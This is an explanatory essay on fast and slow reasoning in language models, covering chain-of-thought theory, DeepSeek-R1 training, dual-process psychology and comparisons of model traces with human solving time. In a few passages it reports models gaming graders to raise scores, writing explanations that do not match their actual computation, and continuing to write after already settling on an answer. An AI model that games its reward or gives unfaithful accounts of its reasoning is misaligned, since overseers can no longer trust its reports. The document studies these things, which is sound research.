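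For an input of 1,000 tokens, log n is about 10 and n² is a million, so the last row describes what is possible in principle but would often take too much computation. The table also assumes that the numbers inside the network have a precision that grows with the logarithm of the text's length, and the limits on what a transformer can solve depend on unproved conjectures, such as the conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different. The proofs that written steps help assume a simplified form of attention, the operation that combines information from different positions, and a slight change to how the layers rescale their inputs. These proofs show that suitable weights exist but, as Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge, not that training will find them.

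### Testing the theory

In an early experiment, *Statler* (2023) tested whether GPT-3 could track a ball under one of three cups as the cups were swapped. With one prompt, the model gave only the ball's final position. With another, it read the whole list of swaps and then gave all the intermediate positions. With a third, it gave the position right after each swap. The model did best with the third prompt, and the advantage grew with the number of swaps.

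In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on a version of the five-cup problem with 60 possible answers, where guessing succeeds 1.7 percent of the time. Networks that wrote down every arrangement were always right on lists of up to 128 moves. When the researchers replaced the written arrangements with filler or random symbols, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 percent.

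Other networks had to work without writing anything down. In one pass, networks with two layers could follow about 8 moves, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110. He and colleagues also trained networks to write down only some of the arrangements, such as every second one, and these networks did no better than guessing. The training probably caused this failure, because a four-layer network learned to combine 30 moves in one pass when it received the correct arrangement at every position.

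The researchers then described the problem in words to Qwen3 models from 2025. An object starts in one of 60 orientations, and the model has to name its orientation after a series of rotations. After four rotations, Qwen3-32B was right 62 percent of the time when it could finish its chain of thought, while no model exceeded 3 percent without one. He and colleagues take this as confirmation of the theory, but one pass should be enough for four rotations, since a two-layer network learned to combine eight moves. Without a chain, the Qwen models also did just as badly on two comparison problems that one pass can solve in principle. The results therefore reflect what these models had learned rather than the limits of their depth. Even with a full chain of thought, the models were unreliable. Qwen3-32B fell to 29 percent at eight rotations, and no model got more than 7.5 percent right beyond eight.

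Nobody knows how much one pass could achieve on mathematics, so He et al. measured how much accuracy reasoning models lose without their chains of thought. Replacing the chain with filler lowered four models' accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 82 points on the 2024 AIME, a harder American competition. These losses may overstate what the chain contributes, because the models had learned to reason at length and then had to answer without doing so.

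The researchers also cut chains short. With only the first quarter, half or three quarters of its chain, Qwen3-32B solved 13, 33 and 60 percent of the AIME problems, respectively. The correct answer already appeared in the kept text for 16, 38 and 68 percent of problems. So the models mostly arrived at their answers along the way rather than starting with them, though these results don't show whether the text describes the actual computation.

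A longer text might also help merely because it gives the network more positions in which to compute. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (Jang, Yang and Augenstein, 2025) tested this by inserting spaces, full stops and other meaningless tokens before the answer to multiple-choice questions. A model with 1.7 billion weights gained up to 12.4 points, but larger models gained much less, and accuracy usually collapsed with more than about a thousand added tokens. Filler enters the network all at once, so it adds positions to a single pass but doesn't add more passes. It can help with work that the network can do in parallel, but it cannot carry an arrangement of cups from one pass to the next.

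### How training produces long chains

Reasoning models learn to write useful chains mainly through reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The first version, R1-Zero, started from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and used no worked solutions by people. Training repeated these steps:

1. A template tells the model to reason first and then give an answer.
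2. The model writes 16 solutions to the same question.
3. A program compares each final answer with the known one or, for programming tasks, runs the code on test cases. It rewards correct answers and adherence to the template.
4. The program works out how far each solution's reward lies above or below the average for that question.
5. The training software adjusts the weights so that the tokens of above-average solutions become more probable and those of below-average ones less probable.

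Step 4 uses the formula

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / standard deviation of r,

where rᵢ is the reward of solution i. Suppose that 4 of the 16 solutions are correct and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct solution gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, none stands out and the model learns nothing from the question. Two further terms in the calculation keep each adjustment small.

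DeepSeek did not grade the reasoning itself. It avoided using a second neural network for this because, over long training, a model tends to find ways to raise its score without reasoning better. Every token in a correct solution gets the same credit, including those in useless or mistaken steps, but over many samples the habits that lead to correct answers become more common.

Over 10,400 training rounds of 32 questions each, the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the final score to 86.7 percent. The model's solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, though DeepSeek never rewarded length. It increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, and at one point it began to write "wait" much more often before going back over a step. After about 8,200 rounds, DeepSeek doubled the maximum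 solution length to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek therefore began by training on thousands of readable examples. It then used reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance. Next, DeepSeek trained the model on a mix of its own best solutions and other material, about 800,000 samples according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). A last round of reinforcement learning also covered helpfulness and safety.

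### Choosing how long to think

Many 2026 models, including Claude Opus 5.5, have an effort setting that lets the user choose how much the model reasons before answering. The setting does not change the model's weights. A higher setting generally produces a longer chain of reasoning, so the same network makes more passes and the answer takes longer and costs more.

A fixed limit on the number of tokens is a cruder control, but its effects are easier to measure. When He and colleagues limited the Qwen3 models to between 0 and 2,048 tokens of reasoning, the chain of thought made no difference on the rotation problem until the limit reached 512 tokens. With 2,048 tokens, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 62 percent at 4 rotations to 7.5 percent at 12. The theory predicts this kind of decline, because a limit that is generous for a short problem eventually becomes too small as the problem grows.

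Models also adjust the length of their reasoning by themselves. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, gave DeepSeek models records of trials with 3 to 16 variables, each 0 or 1, and asked them to find the two that determined the outcome according to a stated rule. When DeepSeek-V3 had to answer directly, it failed almost as soon as the number of variables rose. When it wrote out its reasoning, it did well with most rules but got worse with "exclusive or", where the outcome is 1 if exactly one of the two variables is 1. R1 stayed close to perfect with every rule.

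"Exclusive or" is harder because each trial rules out less. Sixteen variables form 120 pairs. If eight of the variables are 1 and the outcome is 1, the rule "and" leaves only the 28 pairs in which both are 1, whereas "exclusive or" leaves 64. The reasoning models wrote more when there were more variables or trials, and more for "exclusive or" than for "and", although nobody had set a level of effort. With few variables they usually tested one pair after another, and with many they more often went through the trials and struck out the pairs each one excluded. Hu and colleagues used another language model to identify the method, and it agreed with human labels 86 percent of the time. The comparison between V3 with and without written steps is especially useful because both conditions use the same weights.

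### Turning slow answers into fast ones

A person who practises a skill long enough, like Kahneman's nurse, no longer has to think through each step. In 2024, Yu and colleagues tried something similar with language models. They had a model answer questions by a slow method, then trained it to give the resulting answers directly, without the intermediate text. *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM* (2024) summarises this work as making the models cheaper to run and improving their performance. LeCun's plan to train a fast policy network on the results of slow planning has the same purpose.

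Some slow methods look well suited to this. In *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (2023), a model first rewrites its input without the irrelevant parts and then answers from the rewritten version. The rewriting takes many passes, but a network may be able to recognise the irrelevant sentences all at once. The cups are different because a distilled model that answers in one pass is still a transformer of fixed depth. As He and colleagues point out, training cannot make such a model follow lists of every length. Practice can make short or familiar lists automatic, but the model has to go back to writing out the steps for longer ones.

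DeepSeek also uses the term "distillation" for training small models on R1's solutions, but those models learn to write long chains of reasoning themselves, so they too reason slowly instead of answering at once.

### Where each style does better

More deliberation doesn't always improve the answer. Ziabari and colleagues tested this with 2,000 questions based on ten mental shortcuts from Kahneman's book. Each question had two valid answers, one intuitive and one analytical. Cognitive scientists wrote the first examples, GPT-4o produced more, and the scientists revised about a fifth of them. The researchers kept the average lengths of the two kinds of answer close (82 and 84 tokens) so that a model couldn't just learn to prefer longer text.

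They then trained copies of Llama-3-8B to prefer one kind of answer over the other and gave them 13 standard tests. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on seven of the tests for one of two training methods.

| Test | Trained on analytical answers | Original model | Trained on intuitive answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AddSub (addition and subtraction) | 89.9 | 82.5 | 80.8 |
| SingleEq (problems with one equation) | 94.4 | 90.7 | 77.2 |
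| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.4 | 78.5 | 77.0 |
| Joining the last letters of words | 86.2 | 84.0 | 83.8 |
| StrategyQA (general knowledge) | 60.9 | 67.6 | 68.2 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 67.9 | 71.1 | 72.2 |
| COM2SENSE (common sense) | 76.4 | 79.0 | 80.0 |

The analytical version did better at arithmetic and the intuitive version at common sense, but intuitive training added only about a point to the original model's common-sense scores. Most of the difference in common sense came from the analytical version getting worse. The size of the effect also depended on the training method. With the other method, the two versions scored almost the same on StrategyQA, at 67.4 and 67.7 percent, and the gap on SingleEq shrank from 17 points to 7. Mistral-7B showed a similar trade-off, with analytical training raising its AddSub score by 6.8 points and lowering its StrategyQA score by 8.6.

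When Ziabari and colleagues mixed the two kinds of training answers, accuracy changed steadily with the proportions. They also ran both versions on each question and kept the answer from the version whose token probabilities were more concentrated and more stable. This combination did better on nearly all the tests. The choice between fast and slow therefore matters, but these models have only 7 and 8 billion weights and learned from short answers, unlike reasoning models that write thousands of tokens.

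### Whether training adds a new ability

A common objection to claims about reasoning models is that reinforcement learning only brings out what the base model could already do. The training procedure partly supports this, since it can only reinforce solutions that the model happens to write, and R1-Zero's base model already solved 15.6 percent of the AIME problems on average. Ziabari and colleagues make a similar assumption, because prompts alone can push a model towards fast or slow thinking. They also cite Wang and Zhou, who obtained chains of thought from base models without asking for them, by changing how the software picks tokens.

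DeepSeek argues instead that training without human examples lets new ways of reasoning emerge. The rise from 15.6 to 77.9 percent doesn't settle the matter, because the base model's score is an average. The base model could have solved a few problems every time, or many problems occasionally. In the second case, training would mostly have made rare successes common. Hu and colleagues' results are just as ambiguous, since R1's advantage with "exclusive or" might come from a new method or from more reliable use of an old one.

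Much depends on what "could already do" means. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, the chance that at least one of 16 solutions is correct is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15 percent. Over repeated rounds, training can make such successes more frequent. A user who asks once before training and once after would see the model fail and then succeed, even though it could have produced the solution all along. Training might also enable a model to solve harder problems that it could not solve before, by teaching it a habit on easier ones, such as checking each line. To separate the two cases, researchers would have to give the base model very many attempts at each problem and see which problems it never solves.

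If the objection is right, reinforcement learning plays a smaller part in producing deliberation. But that wouldn't strengthen the case for a separate slow module, because the base model would already have had the ability and only needed enough passes to use it.

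## The view that the two-system labels do not fit language models

The previous two views disagree about how a machine could acquire a System 2, but both accept the division into two systems. Some psychologists doubt that human thinking divides this way. AI researchers also apply the labels to language models in incompatible ways, and what they have found inside the models fits neither label well.

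### The quarrel in psychology

If there are two kinds of thinking, the features usually used to distinguish them should come in two sets. An unconscious process, for example, should also be effortless, unintentional and hard to stop. In *The Insidious Number Two* (2018), the Yale psychologists David Melnikoff and John Bargh restate their objection that nobody has shown these features to go together, and they argue that psychologists should abandon the two types.

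The essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* quotes a passage that uses the bat-and-ball puzzle as an example. The first answer people think of, 10 cents, is uncontrollable, because no experimenter has found a way to make them think of 8 or 13 cents instead. But it is also intentional, because it occurs only to people who are trying to solve the puzzle.

*The Unity of Higher Cognition* (Sorensen, 2016) discusses more such mixtures. For example, people judge the size of Arabic numerals automatically, in about 200 milliseconds, although numerals are far too recent for evolution to have produced a special ability to read them. Sorensen adds that some features go together only because of what the words mean. An automatic process is bound to be fairly quick, so finding that it is quick doesn't support the two-system theory.

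Five defenders, including Evans and Stanovich, replied that a dual-process theory needs only one defining feature and that the critics had attacked a list of features no current theory depends on. Melnikoff and Bargh answered that a defining feature predicts nothing if it is unconnected to anything else. They also quoted recent passages in which the defenders describe one kind of thinking as fast and undemanding and the other as slow and demanding.

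Their answer goes too far, because researchers can derive predictions from a defining feature alone. If deliberation requires working memory, giving people something to memorise should disrupt deliberation but not intuition, as the experiments on believable arguments found. But the effect is often small. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, cites a large study in which such interference lowered accuracy on various classic puzzles only from 62 to 52 percent.

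De Neys, one of the five defenders, rejects the standard theory's assumption that some answers can be reached only by deliberation. In the experiments he relies on, people answer a puzzle twice, first under time pressure, often while memorising something, and then with as much time as they like. Most people who end up with 5 cents had already answered 5 cents the first time. Frederick's crossed-out tens show that some people correct themselves, but these studies suggest that they are a minority.

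Even people who get such puzzles wrong seem to notice a problem. In one puzzle, people choose between a small tray with 1 red marble in 10 and a large tray with 9 in 100, and win a prize if they draw a red marble. Many choose the large tray, although its odds are worse. On puzzles like this, people tend to give the tempting answer more slowly and less confidently when it is wrong than when it is correct, as it would be with 11 red marbles in the large tray.

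De Neys also finds a logical gap in the standard theory. Deliberation is supposed to step in when its answer conflicts with intuition, but nobody can detect that conflict before deliberation has produced an answer. He now makes the same objection to the low-effort monitor that he and Glumicic once proposed. In his own model, the competing answers are all intuitions with different strengths, and a person's uncertainty is

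U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|,

where I₁ and I₂ are the strengths of the two leading intuitions, between 0 and 1. With strengths of 0.9 and 0.2, U is 0.3 and the person simply answers. With strengths of 0.6 and 0.5, U is 0.9, and if that exceeds a threshold, the person deliberates until one intuition is clearly stronger or the effort no longer seems worthwhile.

De Neys concedes that experimenters can never be certain they have prevented all deliberation. Low, Butterfill and Michael (2023) reply in *A view from mindreading on fast-and-slow thinking* that research on how people work out what others think contains plenty of evidence for answers that only one of the two processes produces. Feiman (2023) objects in *Conflict Paradigms Cannot Reveal Competence* that tasks in which two processes interfere with each other reveal little about how each works on its own. But if De Neys is right about the bat-and-ball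 puzzle, a correct answer is not a sign of deliberation in people, and it can't be one in a language model either.

### One machine, two labels

In a 2023 article in *Nature Computational Science*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosiński describe a language model's next-word generation as "system-1-like". They compare the steps a model writes out to the notepads people use to support System 2 thinking. Roitman calls the same kind of model a System 2 machine because it writes one token after another. All four agree about how the models work but compare them with different things.

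| Source | System 1 | System 2 | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagendorff and colleagues | A model answering at once | The same model writing out steps | The model |
| Roitman | A model that returns probabilities in one pass | A model that writes text | The decision to be made |
| *From System 1 to System 2* (2025) | Ordinary language models such as GPT-4o | Reasoning models such as o1 | Writing one token at a time |
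| Figure, for its Helix robot | The small motor network | The large vision-language model | The robot and its task |

A three-word answer from GPT-4o to the bat-and-ball puzzle counts as System 1 in the first and third rows of the table and as System 2 in the second. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the labels for two different distinctions within a few sentences. It first assigns immediate answers to System 1 and step-by-step methods to System 2, then assigns the language model itself to System 1 and its tools to System 2. A model that writes a long chain of thought without tools is therefore System 2 by the first distinction and System 1 by the second.

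A label can depend on a comparison and still be useful. A town can be upstream of one bridge and downstream of another, and "upstream" is clear as long as the speaker names the bridge. It is harder to explain something with such a label. In Hagendorff and colleagues' comparison, saying that a model got a puzzle wrong because it used System 1 means that it got the puzzle wrong because it answered without writing any steps. The missing steps may well explain the mistake, but the label adds nothing unless it also predicts something else.

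If the labels fit, a model's quick answers should also contain the mistakes people make when they answer quickly. Older models did make these mistakes, but Hagendorff and colleagues found that newer ones stayed accurate even without writing out steps. They concluded that the models' System 1 had improved. This is consistent with Evans and Stanovich, who never held that intuitive answers must be wrong. But because the System 1 label fits right and wrong answers equally well, it cannot explain why a model gives one or the other.

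In an earlier version of the study, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) limit the comparison to behaviour. They write that intuitions "obviously never occur as a mechanism" inside the models. But their tests recorded only the models' answers, which can't show what mechanism produced them.

### Steps and plans inside the network

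In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the internal mechanisms of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by their employer, Anthropic. They trained a second network, easier to interpret, to imitate parts of the model. It has 30 million features, which are units that often represent something recognisable, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". They traced which features influenced which others on a given input, then checked the results by suppressing or strengthening the same features in the original model.

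In one test, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found that it used a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, and also worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. When they suppressed the features for Dallas, the features for Texas weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". The model therefore used Texas as an intermediate result, although it wrote nothing before answering.

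The second test was a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it", and the model's second line ended with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, so it did not wait until the end of the line to look for a rhyme. The researchers could change the probability of the last word by suppressing these features and adding the one for "green", but only if they did so at the line break.

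These results count against the idea that a forward pass only retrieves an association. The couplet also shows that later passes can use information that isn't in the text. The line break doesn't mention rabbits, but later passes can use what the network computed there. This resembles working memory, which Evans and Stanovich use to define deliberate thinking, but it happened in what Hagendorff and colleagues would call the System 1 part of the model. The couplet also weakens LeCun's objection that language models never consider where a sentence is going. But keeping two rhymes available is much less than predicting the results of several plans and choosing the one with the best predicted result, as his Mode 2 does.

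Lindsey and colleagues' examples show that a model can take such steps and make such plans, but we don't know how often it does. They gained satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the inputs they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. They found planned words in about half of the poems, and they can't tell whether the model didn't plan in the others or their method missed the plans.

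Other systems do extra computation without writing out any readable reasoning. In Coda-Forno and colleagues' system, a second network passes vectors to the first. Jang and colleagues inserted filler tokens, which gave a model more room to compute but contained no reasoning. Both methods count as System 2 if the term means more computation, but not if it means reasoning that someone could follow and check.

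### Whether the written steps are the real ones

A chain of thought reads like deliberation, but this is weak evidence that the model is deliberating if the text doesn't describe how it reached its answer. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic asks whether the steps Claude writes out are the ones it actually took, or whether it sometimes makes up "a plausible argument for a foregone conclusion".

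The summary *How a LLM thinks* reports that the researchers traced how the model added two-digit numbers and then asked it how it had done so. Its explanation didn't match the process they had traced. Similarly, participants in Wason's card task explained their choices by a logic they had not used. De Neys reports that people who solve a reasoning puzzle correctly under time pressure often struggle to justify their answer, although they can usually do so after deliberating.

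But the model gave its explanation after the answer, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it, as filler experiments by He and colleagues show. A chain of thought can therefore be necessary for an answer without being a full account of how the model reached it. A model that tracks the five cups by writing down each arrangement uses those arrangements, but the text doesn't show how it worked out each one from the last. When a model could have answered without any steps, the reader has even less reason to assume that the steps produced the answer.

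### Thinking for as long as it pays

The main alternative to two systems is a single scale. On this view, a thinker can do more or less computation, and how much it does depends on what it expects to gain. The idea goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who argued in the 1950s that people with limited time and memory settle for an option that is good enough. Hu and colleagues describe a modern version called resource rationality, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths formalised in 2020. A resource-rational thinker chooses the amount of computation, c, that maximises

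expected value of the answer after computing c − cost of c.

Suppose a correct answer earns 10 points, with 1 point deducted for a short chain of thought and 3 for a long one. The table shows the percentage chance of a correct answer and, in brackets, the points left after the deduction.

| Question | Answer at once | Short chain | Long chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% (9.5) | 98% (8.8) | 99% (6.9) |
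| Moderately hard | 60% (6.0) | 80% (7.0) | 90% (6.0) |
| Hopeless | 5% (0.5) | 6% (−0.4) | 7% (−2.3) |

The thinker should answer the easy question at once, give the moderately hard one some thought, and guess on the hopeless one. If the penalty for time tripled, it should answer the moderately hard question at once too, because a short chain of thought would then leave only 5 points.

The single-scale view predicts that effort will vary by degrees, depend on the resources it requires, and be low on problems that more thought cannot solve, however difficult they are. Dividing thinking into two systems does not imply any of this, though a dual-process theorist could add rules that do. A theory in which conflict between answers triggers deliberation gives no reason to expect less effort on problems that more thought cannot solve.

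Hu and colleagues claim to have found resource rationality in language models that nobody had rewarded for saving effort. Their evidence is that, as the number of variables grew, the models switched from testing pairs of variables one by one to striking them out trial by trial, which requires more memory. The models struck out pairs slightly less often when they had more trials. Qwen3 models almost never used this method for "exclusive or", where it makes slow progress. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models weigh the benefit of each method against the effort it requires.

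The experiment doesn't establish that, because the researchers never changed the price of a token or asked the models to use fewer tokens. The models may have learned from examples that people handle large tables differently from small ones. The statistical model fitted the choices loosely, with a pseudo-R² of 0.16, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Because the researchers classified each valid solution as one of two methods, their smooth curve shows how often the models used each method, and it would look the same if each model had two distinct ways of thinking and chose between them.

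A single scale also has a problem, because computation isn't a single quantity. Filler tokens and written steps both add computation, but only written steps add the sequential kind that helps with the five cups. More thinking can also be worse than none, as it was for the model whose reasoning Chen and colleagues cut short. Defenders of resource rationality can reply that such a short chain had no expected benefit. But if they work out the benefits after seeing the results, their theory can fit any result. A proper test would have to measure the benefits of thinking and the resources it uses first, and then predict how long the model thinks.

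De Neys points out that a theory with one kind of thinking still has to explain why people sometimes keep thinking when they already have a tempting answer. Resource rationality describes when more thinking would be worthwhile, but not how a thinker can tell. De Neys's measure of uncertainty is one possible way to tell.

### The labels in engineering

Engineers can accept most of these objections and keep the labels. Roitman summarises the psychologists' criticisms and says that he uses the terms only to sort systems by whether they compute in one pass or many, and whether they work with fixed options or free text. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), a study of agents that operate software through its screens, likens low and high reasoning settings to the two systems and calls the parallel "functional rather than mechanistic". If the labels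 describe only a system's inputs, outputs and use of resources, neither the dispute over human thinking nor the tracing of circuits can refute them.

Used this way, the labels identify a choice developers have to make. *DynamicMind* (2025) describes a small trained router that reads each question and chooses a fast, normal or slow mode for the same language model. The two-system theory has no middle mode, but the designers could add one because they were deciding how much computation to use, not describing a mind. A company that pays for every token has good reason to allocate computation in the same way.

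The labels are less confusing when they describe a way of running a model instead of the model itself. Gemma-4-31B is a System 2 machine in Roitman's sense because it writes text, but Chen and colleagues had it choose among fixed options in a single pass, as a "System 1 model" does. The terms "one pass" and "long chain of thought" mark the same difference without implying that the quick answer is biased or the slow one correct.

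## Do models' quick and slow answers resemble people's?

People who answer the bat-and-ball puzzle quickly tend to make the same mistake, and people generally spend longer on harder problems. Researchers have looked for both patterns in language models by comparing models' wrong answers with people's, and the length of a model's chain of thought with the time people take on the same problem.

### Puzzles that invite a wrong answer

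The main comparison of wrong answers is several years old and covers only OpenAI models up to ChatGPT-4. For *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) wrote 150 new puzzles in the style of the Cognitive Reflection Test, because the models had probably seen the originals and their solutions during training. Fifty had the structure of the bat-and-ball puzzle. Another fifty were about growth. One example is a colony of bats that doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days. Asked when the cave is half full, many people say after 30 days, but the correct answer is 59.

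| Who answered | Correct (%) | Tempting wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38 | 55 |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5 | 80 |
| GPT-3-davinci-003, told to use algebra | 28 | 29 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59 | 15 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96 | 0 |
| ChatGPT-4, told not to explain its reasoning | 88 | 10 |

The smallest models rarely gave the tempting answer, because they mostly failed to understand the question. GPT-3-davinci-003 understood enough to halve 60 but usually stopped there. When the researchers told it to use algebra, it wrote out steps and gave the tempting answer much less often, though many of its solutions were wrong in other ways. The ChatGPT models usually wrote out steps without being told to.

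The earlier results fit a simple mapping in which an immediate answer is System 1 and a worked answer is System 2, but the last row of the table does not. ChatGPT-4 still solved 88 percent of the puzzles when it could no longer write out its reasoning. If it had avoided the trap only by doing so, most of the tempting answers should have returned. ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy showed no reliable change.

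Hagendorff and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT had developed good intuitions from similar puzzles. To test whether this was possible, they showed GPT-3-davinci-003 solved examples before each question. After 30 examples, its accuracy on puzzles like the bat and ball rose from 0 to 78 percent. The answer to all of these puzzles is half the difference between the two prices stated in the question, so a model that has learned this formula doesn't need to set up an equation. The experiment shows that examples can replace written steps, but not that ChatGPT-4 learned this way. It may instead have worked through several steps inside the network, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it got from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Puzzles with an unfamiliar structure would help distinguish the two explanations.

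The researchers found the same pattern with semantic illusions, questions with a false assumption that people tend to overlook. Many people say two when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although Noah built the Ark. GPT-3-davinci-003 missed the false assumption in 72 percent of 50 such questions, while ChatGPT-4 identified it in 88 percent. The researchers counted a mistake as an illusion only if the model answered correctly when they asked about the relevant fact separately.

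Models don't share all of people's errors. Suppose a car won't start, and the cause could be a flat battery or an empty tank. Finding that the tank is empty makes a flat battery less likely, but people usually don't lower their estimate of that chance enough. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* reports that most models don't make this error and reason more strictly by rule, whereas people seem to allow for causes that nobody has mentioned.

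### Thinking time and trace length

With reasoning models, researchers could compare slow answers too. Andrea de Varda and colleagues at MIT made the best-known comparison in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, published in *PNAS* in 2025. They gave people and models the same problems, timed the people, and counted the tokens in each model's chain of thought, or trace. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains that a model's speed depends mostly on its hardware, so they did not time the models.

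The problems were of seven kinds, including arithmetic, intuitive reasoning and the ARC challenge, in which a solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another and applies the same change to a new grid. Within each kind, DeepSeek-R1 tended to write more on the problems that took people longer. The average correlation was 0.57, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The square of that correlation, 0.32, is the share of the variation in the length of the model's output that people's solving time accounts for.

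De Varda and colleagues also averaged the results for each of the seven kinds of problem, and the correlation between people's and models' averages was 0.97. A high correlation is easier to get this way because averaging removes the peculiarities of individual problems, and because the seven kinds range from short sums to the ARC grids, which took both people and models the longest. The 0.57 is therefore a better measure of how closely models follow people from one problem to the next.

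### The dispute over the correlation

Three letters to *PNAS* questioned the result. In one, *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) objected that de Varda's team had assumed a causal connection without testing it. If a hard problem needs a long trace, making the model think more or less should change its accuracy. Vankov and colleagues changed the effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and found almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. The model also wrote long traces for questions as simple as "2 + 2 = ?". They concluded that reasoning models may have learned to be wordy rather than to adjust their computation to the problem.

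De Varda and colleagues replied that trace length is related to accuracy and rises with several sources of difficulty. A model can write some text even for a trivial question and still write more for harder ones.

Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, then tested whether the effort setting changes the match with people. They ran GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high effort on six of the original tasks, leaving out ARC. For each task and setting they calculated

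r = correlation of (log of tokens written, log of human response time).

Every correlation was positive, and the averages were nearly the same at all three settings. Hu and Wang argue that a model learns during training how to distribute its effort across problems, and that the setting only limits the maximum length.

But the effort setting hardly changed the length of the traces. On arithmetic, the models wrote about as much at high effort as at low effort, and even on the tasks with longer traces, the change was small compared with the differences between tasks. With nearly the same token counts, the correlation with human response times had to stay nearly the same too. The statistical test was also inconclusive. The results were about 2.4 times as likely if the setting made no difference as if it made one, and moderate evidence conventionally requires a factor of at least three.

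The same problem weakens the experiment by Vankov and colleagues, because an effort setting that barely changes how much a model writes cannot show whether writing matters. The filler experiments by He and colleagues are better evidence. They suggest that the text contributes to the answer in competition mathematics, though it may well not on simple sums.

In a separate letter, Yueqing Hu, who co-wrote the paper on the effort experiment, argued that a trace may help the model produce its later text without recording the computation behind the answer. De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace's length can measure how much work a problem takes even if the trace isn't a faithful record. Similarly, a person muttering through a problem might misdescribe how she solves it but still mutter for longer when it is hard.

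Their reply works only if models stop writing when they have finished thinking, and models often don't. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning Theater* that models can become strongly confident of their final answer and go on writing without revealing it. The researchers detected this with probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity. Stopping the models early saved up to 68 percent of the tokens with little loss of accuracy, according to a summary by Goodfire, the company behind the study.

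Goodfire reports that the surplus's share of the trace varies with the difficulty of the task, so token counts misrepresent how much more computation a hard problem needs than an easy one. A constant share would not affect the correlation. *Performative Thinking?*, which Kambhampati co-wrote, describes the relation between trace length and difficulty as brittle, but it studied transformers trained from scratch, which may use their traces differently from commercial reasoning models.

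### Giving up and carrying on

A problem can take a long time because it needs many steps or because the solver is stuck. The correlation doesn't distinguish between these causes. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, separated them by reanalysing the data de Varda's team released. Wang first checked whether the problems that took people longer also took models longer, then compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem.

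On the ARC grids, people who solved a problem had typically spent about 27 percent longer on it than people who failed it. Models showed the opposite pattern, with failed traces on average about 2.2 times as long as successful ones before adjusting for difficulty. Some of that difference arises because hard problems produce both long traces and failures. When Wang compared attempts at the same problem, the ratio of successful to failed duration was still about half as large for models as for people.

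Some people who failed apparently gave up early, while others worked hard without success. In the quickest quarter of failed attempts, the typical person made 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. The models' failed traces contained more expressions such as "wait" and "actually" than successful traces of similar length.

The direction was the same in intuitive reasoning. People's correct answers took about 10 percent longer than their wrong ones, a difference that could be due to chance, while the models' correct traces were about 28 percent shorter than their wrong ones. In a third task, relational reasoning, the result depended on the method. Both people and models took longer over correct answers when Wang analysed them separately, but the direction reversed for the models when he put both into one analysis with the same problems. Each model made only five to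 eight errors, which is too few to settle the question.

The data also contain only one attempt by each model at each problem. Wang therefore compared models that solved a problem with models that failed it, and cannot say whether a single model would write more on its failed attempts than on its successful ones. Even so, the results on the grids show that the original correlation is incomplete, because people and models can agree about which problems are hard and still differ in when they stop. A resource-rational thinker would give up on a problem that more thought is unlikely to solve, and people come closer to doing this than the models do.

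### Explanations and made-up words

Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, tested abductive reasoning, which means choosing the best explanation for some facts. De Varda's team had not used this kind of problem. In one problem, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The solver has to decide whether Alec jumped up in front of everyone or his phone rang during a performance. Arthur chose such problems because their form doesn't show how hard they are. In a logic problem, a model might learn that certain patterns of "all" and "some" usually call for a longer answer, and write more without searching for the answer.

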